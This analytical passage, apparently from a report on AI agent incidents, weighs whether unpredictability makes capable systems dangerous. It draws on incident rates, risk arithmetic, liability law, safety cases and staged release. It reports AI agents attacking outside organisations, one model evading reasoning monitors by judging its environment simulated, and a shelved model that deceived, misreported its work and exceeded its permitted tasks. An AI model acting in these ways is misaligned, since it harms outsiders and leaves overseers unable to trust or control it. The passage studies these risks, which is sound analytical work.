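These cases do not give a single rate of harm. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. In its replica of the Mythos 5 incident, the same model caused serious harm about 80 per cent of the time. Both figures can be right, because the first is an average over all the runs searched, while the replica recreates the circumstances of one incident.

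Suppose that a company carries out *N* runs. Let *a* be the share in which an agent has both the opportunity and a reason to attack an outsider, *u* the rate at which it does so in that situation, and *d* the chance that somebody discovers and reports the attack. The expected number of reported attacks is then

*N* · *a* · *u* · *d*.

Suppose two companies each carry out a million runs and discover every attack. At the first, agents have a chance to attack once in 100,000 runs and take it 80 per cent of the time. At the second, they have a chance once in 1,000 runs and take it 0.8 per cent of the time. Each company can expect to report eight attacks, although the first company's agents are a hundred times as likely to attack when they can. If the first company connects its agents to more outside systems, they may get more chances to attack, and the company may see hundreds of attacks instead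 of eight.

To estimate *u* from real use, a company would need to count the runs in which an agent reached the real internet and had a reason to attack but didn't. Such runs rarely become incidents. The decision by Anthropic's internal research model to stop was recorded only because the model had already broken into a company. A model that noticed the open connection and stopped at once would not appear in the list, so the published cases make agents look worse than a fair sample would.

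Undiscovered cases have the opposite effect. Anthropic's first search missed a break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the break-in happened in January and that the company did not discover it until August. The wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by the end of July, and neither had detected the attacks itself. In early September, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), outside researchers reported about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a little-known German wiki, and OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved. A company that searches hard may therefore report more incidents than one that has worse agents but doesn't look.

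The chance of discovery can also depend on the kind of misconduct. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because its reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. If models that justify themselves well are harder to catch, the record will underrepresent them.

AISI counted actions, Anthropic counted incidents and runs, Wijk and colleagues counted agents, and Swarmchasers counted attempts, so nobody can add the figures up or use them to rank the companies. The denominator matters as much as the unit. More than 90 per cent of the agents active on OpenAI's message board during the attack joined in, but those agents had already found the board. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents in all, about 4 per cent ever used the board, and if it launched 60,000, about 2 per cent did. To predict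 what the next agent will do, a forecaster needs the rate for agents in the same situation, including whether the agent is likely to find 700 others already at work.

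## Whether unpredictability is itself a danger

Britain's AI Security Institute thinks its agents attacked strangers because they kept looking for a way to finish a task. An agent can do that without aiming to hurt anyone. Cases like this support the more general argument that a capable AI system is dangerous if people can't predict what it will do, whatever its aims are.

### From unpredictability to danger

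The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People build safeguards against behaviour that they foresee.
2. A capable system finds courses of action that nobody foresaw.
3. Some of these courses cause harm that nobody can undo.
4. So a system that people can't predict is a hazard, even if they have no evidence that its aims are bad.

Suppose the administrator of the file store expects that an agent might try to break in, so she locks the folder holding the contract and sets an alarm for failed log-ins. The agent instead finds a scan of the contract on the print server and sends it, with a rival supplier's prices, to an address from an old email. The folder stays locked and the alarm doesn't go off, but nobody can recall the message.

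Some safeguards depend on foresight more than others. A lock on one folder blocks only one route, but a nightly backup can restore a lost file whether an agent, a careless clerk or a burst pipe destroyed it. The incidents of July 2026 are good evidence that capable systems find unforeseen courses of action, and this claim doesn't depend on Yampolskiy's proof that nobody can predict every decision of a superintelligence.

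The premise about irreversible harm is vaguer. "Some" could mean one unforeseen course of action in ten or one in a billion, and the seriousness of the hazard depends on that figure. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake et al., 2025), which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, includes speed, chain reactions and difficulty of reversal in its list of features that contribute to large-scale risks. A leak can have all three. Strangers can copy the leaked file within a minute, a password in it may open other systems, and nobody can make readers forget its contents.

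The danger also depends on what people can't predict. A casino doesn't know where a roulette ball will land on the next spin, but this doesn't put it in danger, because it knows how often each number comes up and limits the size of bets. If the wheel had a bias the casino didn't know about, the losses could bankrupt it.

### Two systems with the same expected harm

Suppose a company will run an agent 10,000 times and can choose between two systems. System A causes harm in one run out of 10,000, and its developer knows this. System B comes from an unfamiliar training method. There is a 10 per cent chance that it causes harm in one run out of 1,000, and otherwise it never causes harm. The expected number of harmful runs is the same for both:

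- System A: 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1
- System B: 0.1 × 10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1

If harmful runs are rare and independent, and the expected number is *m*, the chance of exactly *k* of them is close to e^(−*m*)*m*^*k*/*k*!. For system A, *m* is 1. For system B, *m* is 10 if the company is unlucky and 0 if it is not. This gives the following chances:

| Harmful runs in 10,000 | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
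| None | 37% | 90% |
| One to three | 61% | 0.1% |
| Four or more | 1.9% | 9.9% |

The difference doesn't matter to someone who will use the agent only once, because either system has a one in 10,000 chance of causing harm in a single run. It also matters little to a company if each harmful run costs the same amount, say €20,000, and the company could easily pay for ten of them. The average bill is €20,000 with either system.

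The company should prefer system A if damage grows faster than the number of leaks. One leaked customer file may require only an apology, but ten in a month may drive customers away. Suppose *k* leaks do *k*² units of damage. The average damage is then the variance of the number of leaks plus the square of its mean, which is 1 + 1 = 2 for system A and 10 + 1 = 11 for system B. System A is also better if the company has planned for a known rate. If its staff can repair the damage from at most three harmful runs, system B is about five times as likely as system A to overwhelm them.

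Irreversibility is a reason to avoid a harm, but the less predictable system is sometimes more likely to avoid it. Suppose a single harmful run would bankrupt the company, so that a second could do no further damage. System A has a 63 per cent chance of bankrupting it, and system B has a 10 per cent chance. The company should choose B, although B's rate of harmful runs is uncertain.

The company can also learn about system B while using it. One harmful run would prove that the company has the bad version, and if the company then stops using it, the expected number of harmful runs falls from 1 to about 0.1. The company learns nothing from a harmful run by system A, because it already knew the rate. System B loses this advantage if the company starts all 10,000 runs at once or takes months to notice the first harm.

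The 10 per cent chance of a bad version is the hardest figure to get in practice. A developer can check system A's rate by running it a million times in a replica, but nobody can invent a new training method a million times to see how often it goes wrong. If one expert puts the chance of a bad version at 1 per cent and another at 50 per cent, the expected number of harmful runs could be from 0.1 to 5, and the company doesn't know how large a margin to allow. The strongest case for treating unpredictability as a hazard is that the company has to act on a figure it can't check.

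### A system that reliably causes harm

A third system that caused harm in every run would be perfectly predictable and much worse than the other two, so predictability can't be what makes a system safe. But no responsible company would run it. A good prediction lets people refuse or change a system before it does damage.

Suppose the work an agent does in 10,000 runs is worth as much as avoiding three harmful runs. Without a test, system B is worth 3 − 1 = 2 on average. With a perfect test, the company would use system B only if it had the harmless version, so the average value would be 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The company therefore loses 0.7 on average if it can't predict which version it has. System A is worth 2 with or without such a test.

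The benefit depends on who makes the choice, though. A criminal who wants to defraud pensioners would also benefit from an agent that does so reliably.

### Unpredictable people

Unpredictability alone does not make something dangerous. Companies can safely employ thousands of people without being able to predict what each will do next.

Employers have long experience of how often staff steal or make mistakes, so a new clerk is more like system A, while a new model is more like system B. Copies of one model also tend to fail together, which a thousand clerks seldom do. A clerk who leaks one file needs time to leak the next, so a colleague may stop her.

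Even so, one person can do enormous damage. In 1995 the British bank Barings collapsed after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost £827 million in unauthorised trades. Barings had let him both make trades and oversee the records of them. Banks usually guard against this by giving the two jobs to different people, which protects them even if they can't tell which traders will cheat.

Institutions can tolerate unpredictable people if they limit what each person can do, but that doesn't show that the same limits would work for AI. For example, requiring two signatures on a payment protects a company less if both come from copies of the same model.

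### AlphaGo's move 37

People often want a system to do things they wouldn't have thought of. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 was so unusual that some expert commentators took it for a mistake. A network in AlphaGo trained to predict human moves gave it a probability of about one in 10,000. The move was strong, and AlphaGo won the game. If its developers had allowed only moves that experts expected, AlphaGo could not have played this one.

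In the fourth game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, AlphaGo misjudged the position after Lee's 78th move, played several strange moves that were bad, and lost. So people can't tell from a move's strangeness alone whether it is brilliant or a mistake. They could let AlphaGo play strange moves because the worst possible result was a lost game of Go.

How useful novelty is also depends on the job. A company may want surprises from an agent that looks for new medicines, because chemists can test each suggestion before anyone takes it. It probably wants no surprises from an agent that pays invoices. That agent is useful even if it just does faster exactly what a clerk would do.

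### Limits on the effects

An agent that behaves unpredictably can be safe if its effects have a limit. Suppose the company gives its agent a €500 prepaid card and no other way to spend money. Even without knowing what the agent will buy, the administrator knows it can't spend more than €500.

This is an exclusion, and it is usually easier to establish than a forecast of the agent's choices. But the limit has to hold against methods that nobody thought of, as OpenAI's barriers failed to do in July 2026. Let *L* be the most the company can lose if the limit holds, *M* the loss if it fails, and *b* the chance that it fails. The expected loss is then at most

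(1 − *b*)*L* + *bM*.

If *L* is €500, *M* is €10 million and *b* is one in 1,000, this comes to about €10,500, of which €10,000 comes from the chance that the limit fails. Halving the amount on the card would save about €250, while halving the chance of failure would save about €5,000. The company should therefore put most of its effort into making the limit reliable.

The company must also set one limit for all the agents together. If it gives each of 10,000 copies its own card with a €500 limit, they can spend €5 million. A spending limit also does not prevent harm through messages, such as a single false email that could ruin a supplier's reputation.

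Limits on what an AI can do make its unpredictability less dangerous, but only for the kinds of harm they cover. An agent with a reliable spending limit and no way to contact outsiders isn't dangerous merely because nobody knows what it will buy. Predicting an agent's behaviour matters more when it can write to anyone, because it is then harder to limit.

### The responsibility gap

When a machine does something nobody could have predicted, it may also be unclear who is responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines can do things for which nobody deserves the blame. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between actions.

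For ordinary machines, the instructions determine who has control. If someone burns their house down while using a candle in the normal way, they are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes each way. If the vehicle falls into a hole, society accepts the loss without blaming the technician.

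Matthias thinks learning machines will make such cases common. He imagines an office tower lift that adjusts itself to the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, so nobody there could have predicted or prevented the delay.

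Matthias describes how programmers gradually lose control as their methods change. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find and correct any error, but one who trains a neural network can't. If a system learns by trial and error while people are using it, its designer must allow some errors, because the system can't improve without them. If an agent acts out of its creator's sight, she may learn of a fault too late to intervene. Matthias doesn't think society can realistically give up such machines, so he concludes that it needs a new way to deal with responsibility for what they do.

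Matthias also considers whether a known error rate would close the gap. He replies that even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, this doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will, so it doesn't help to assign responsibility. This is a fair point about a single failure, but it leaves out the decision to sell the lifts. A manufacturer who knows that three in a hundred will do worse can warn buyers, fit an override or set money aside for compensation. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. Similarly, a company that chooses system B knows it is taking a 10 per cent risk, even though it can't know whether it has the bad version.

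His argument also fits his lifts better than it fits most language models. The lifts keep learning while in use, but a language model's weights usually stay fixed after release. Developers can therefore test the same model their customers will use, though not on all the customers' files and websites.

### What the law expects people to foresee

Negligence law deals with a similar problem through *foreseeability*. In English law, and in many systems derived from it, a careless person has to pay for damage only if a reasonable person could have foreseen damage of that kind. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship had spilled oil in Sydney harbour, and sparks from welding set it alight. The court accepted that the ship's engineers could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water, so the ship's operators did not have to pay for the fire.

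Someone can be legally liable for harm even if they couldn't have foreseen exactly how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. He won his case because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not.

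This distinction matters for AI agents because their methods are much harder to predict than the kinds of harm they might cause. After the reports of summer 2026, a company would find it hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen an agent attacking outsiders during a hacking test. Even if the company had not foreseen the agent's particular route, that would be a poor defence by the reasoning in *Hughes*. A company also can't protect itself by refusing to test its agents, because the legal standard is what a reasonable developer would have foreseen, and a reasonable developer would have tested them.

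Courts also have to decide how much care is enough. In an American case about a drifting barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that an owner is negligent if she fails to take a precaution for which

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss.

If each harmful run costs €20,000, systems A and B both have an expected loss of €20,000 per 10,000 runs, so the formula justifies the same spending on either. The results differ only if the court also counts the extra damage from many failures happening together. The formula is also hard to apply if the experts' probability estimates differ by a factor of fifty.

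Under some laws, a manufacturer must pay for the harm a defective product causes even if it wasn't at fault. A European directive of 2024, which EU countries must apply from December 2026, extends this rule, called *strict liability*, to software. Unless a country decides otherwise, a manufacturer still escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The responsibility gap might therefore reappear in court as a dispute about what researchers could have known. Liability may lead companies to test more carefully because it determines who pays for harm, but it doesn't itself make an agent more predictable.

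### Predictability in weapons

Military law requires some predictions. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. A commander can't make this comparison if she has no idea what her weapon will do.

Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), asks what it means for military AI to be predictable, how predictable a weapon must be in a particular use, and how anyone could ensure this. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), which announced the study, explains that people disagreed about what "predictability" meant and that its role in compliance with international law was unclear.

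Whether a weapon is predictable enough depends on where it is used. A missile that chooses its own target may be acceptable over an empty sea, where there are no civilians to hit. In a city, the same uncertainty about its choice could make the attack unlawful. The empty sea limits the possible harm, much as the prepaid card limits what the agent can spend.

Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons, argues that people can't keep meaningful control of a weapon unless they understand it well enough to predict what it will do. A commander could also rely on trials that measure how often the weapon hits the wrong target, even if nobody can explain why, but only in conditions like those of the trials. She needs some understanding of how the weapon works to judge whether the coming battle is similar enough.

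### What reports and rules ask of developers

The International AI Safety Report 2026 was written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes its finding that the behaviour of general-purpose models is "often difficult to predict, even for developers". It also quotes a warning about an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* names evaluation awareness as another problem. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the report also attributes the problem partly to companies' economic incentives, which discourage openness.

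The International AI Safety Report collects evidence and doesn't offer a new way to forecast behaviour, but it could prevent some mistakes if it stops governments from treating a good test score as a guarantee. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more directly about improving prediction. Its priorities include risk analysis and prediction, and the assessment of loss-of-control risks.

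The EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose AI models is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies that sign it agree to test a model's propensities as well as its capabilities and affordances. The code lists ten kinds of propensity, including acting without regard for the law, seeking power, colluding with other AI systems and performing unreliably. Signatories must also run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. These requirements should improve prediction, although a company can satisfy them and still fail to think of the test that would reveal a problem.

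Propensities matter less when a company decides whether the risk is acceptable. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires companies to define risk levels by what a model can do, and says only that they "may additionally" use propensities. A capable model that behaves well could therefore be put at the same level as one that behaves badly. This is a sensible precaution if nobody can measure the model's propensities well, because the company then prepares for the worst the model could do.

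The code also requires a safety margin, which limits the harm from a failed prediction. A company setting the margin must consider, among other things, how accurate similar assessments were in the past. If it will accept at most one harmful run in 1,000, and its earlier forecasts were sometimes ten times too low, it should go ahead only if it forecasts fewer than one in 10,000. Some errors in OpenAI's replays of old conversations were about tenfold, so a margin of that size would not be excessive. A margin based on past errors can still be too small for a new kind of model.

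### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain required one for every offshore oil installation after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. AI companies and government institutes have begun to adapt the method to AI.

A safety case might claim that the agent in the file store will not leak the contract. One argument for this is that the agent sent no confidential files to outsiders in 100,000 test runs. Another is that the mail server blocks every message with an attachment unless an employee has approved it. The first argument relies on predicting what the agent will choose to do. The second would hold whatever the agent chose, provided the block works, the employee reads what she approves, and the agent can't copy the contract into the text of a message.

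Writing the argument down lets another person see which predictions the company is relying on and look for a gap, such as the missing rule about the text of messages, though it doesn't make either claim true. The EU code has a similar requirement but doesn't use the term. A company must justify in detail why it accepts its model's risks, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For example, if a company says its agents are safe because they can't reach the internet, everyone knows that the company has to stop once it finds a connection.

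### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives a few users access first and adds more if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to get it within days. OpenAI kept the model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

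This both improves prediction and limits the cost of mistakes. Suppose the company releases system B for 1,000 runs, and allows the other 9,000 only if it sees no harm. If it has the bad version, the chance of no harm in the first stage is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 per cent. The expected number of harmful runs is then

0.1 × (1 + 0.37 × 9) ≈ 0.43,

compared with 1 for a release to everybody at once. After 1,000 runs without harm, the chance that the company has the bad version has also fallen from 10 to about 4 per cent. With system A, the first stage would tell the company nothing new about the rate.

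The calculation assumes that the company notices every harmful run and that the first users resemble the later ones. The second assumption is doubtful if the first users are trusted testers, who have less reason to misuse the model and may watch it more closely.

The company must also be able to withdraw the model. It can do this if the model runs on its own servers, but not once people have downloaded the weights. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave this as a reason for delaying a downloadable model, writing that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back" (quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*). A company can still test such a model with a few users before publishing the weights.

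Developers can also slow down before a release. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August. It also isolated its training systems better, which limits the damage if it mispredicts a model again, and expanded its monitoring, which gives it more evidence for its next prediction. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

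### The model that OpenAI shelved

In late September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately report what it had done, and tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without asking first. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet safety standards.

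OpenAI could not have known which customer's files the model would open without permission, but its tests indicated that such behaviour would be more common than before, which was enough to decide against release. The tests improved prediction, and withholding the model limited the harm that any error in them could cause. The company with a perfect test for system B would have the same advantage, though OpenAI's tests were certainly not perfect.

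OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The next version did not continue this improvement, and its problems would have been hard to foresee from the trend.

The decision also had a drawback. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing demanding tasks without help. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems at OpenAI, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and preventing it from being "lazy" when it meets an obstacle. The new model was less lazy, but it also sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might not have been safe. An agent that looks for another way around a locked folder may save the employee an hour or misuse a password, and training that encourages persistence can make both more likely.

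Nobody will find out how accurate OpenAI's forecast for this model was, because no customers will use the model. A model withheld from customers can still harm other people. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on a model that OpenAI had never released.
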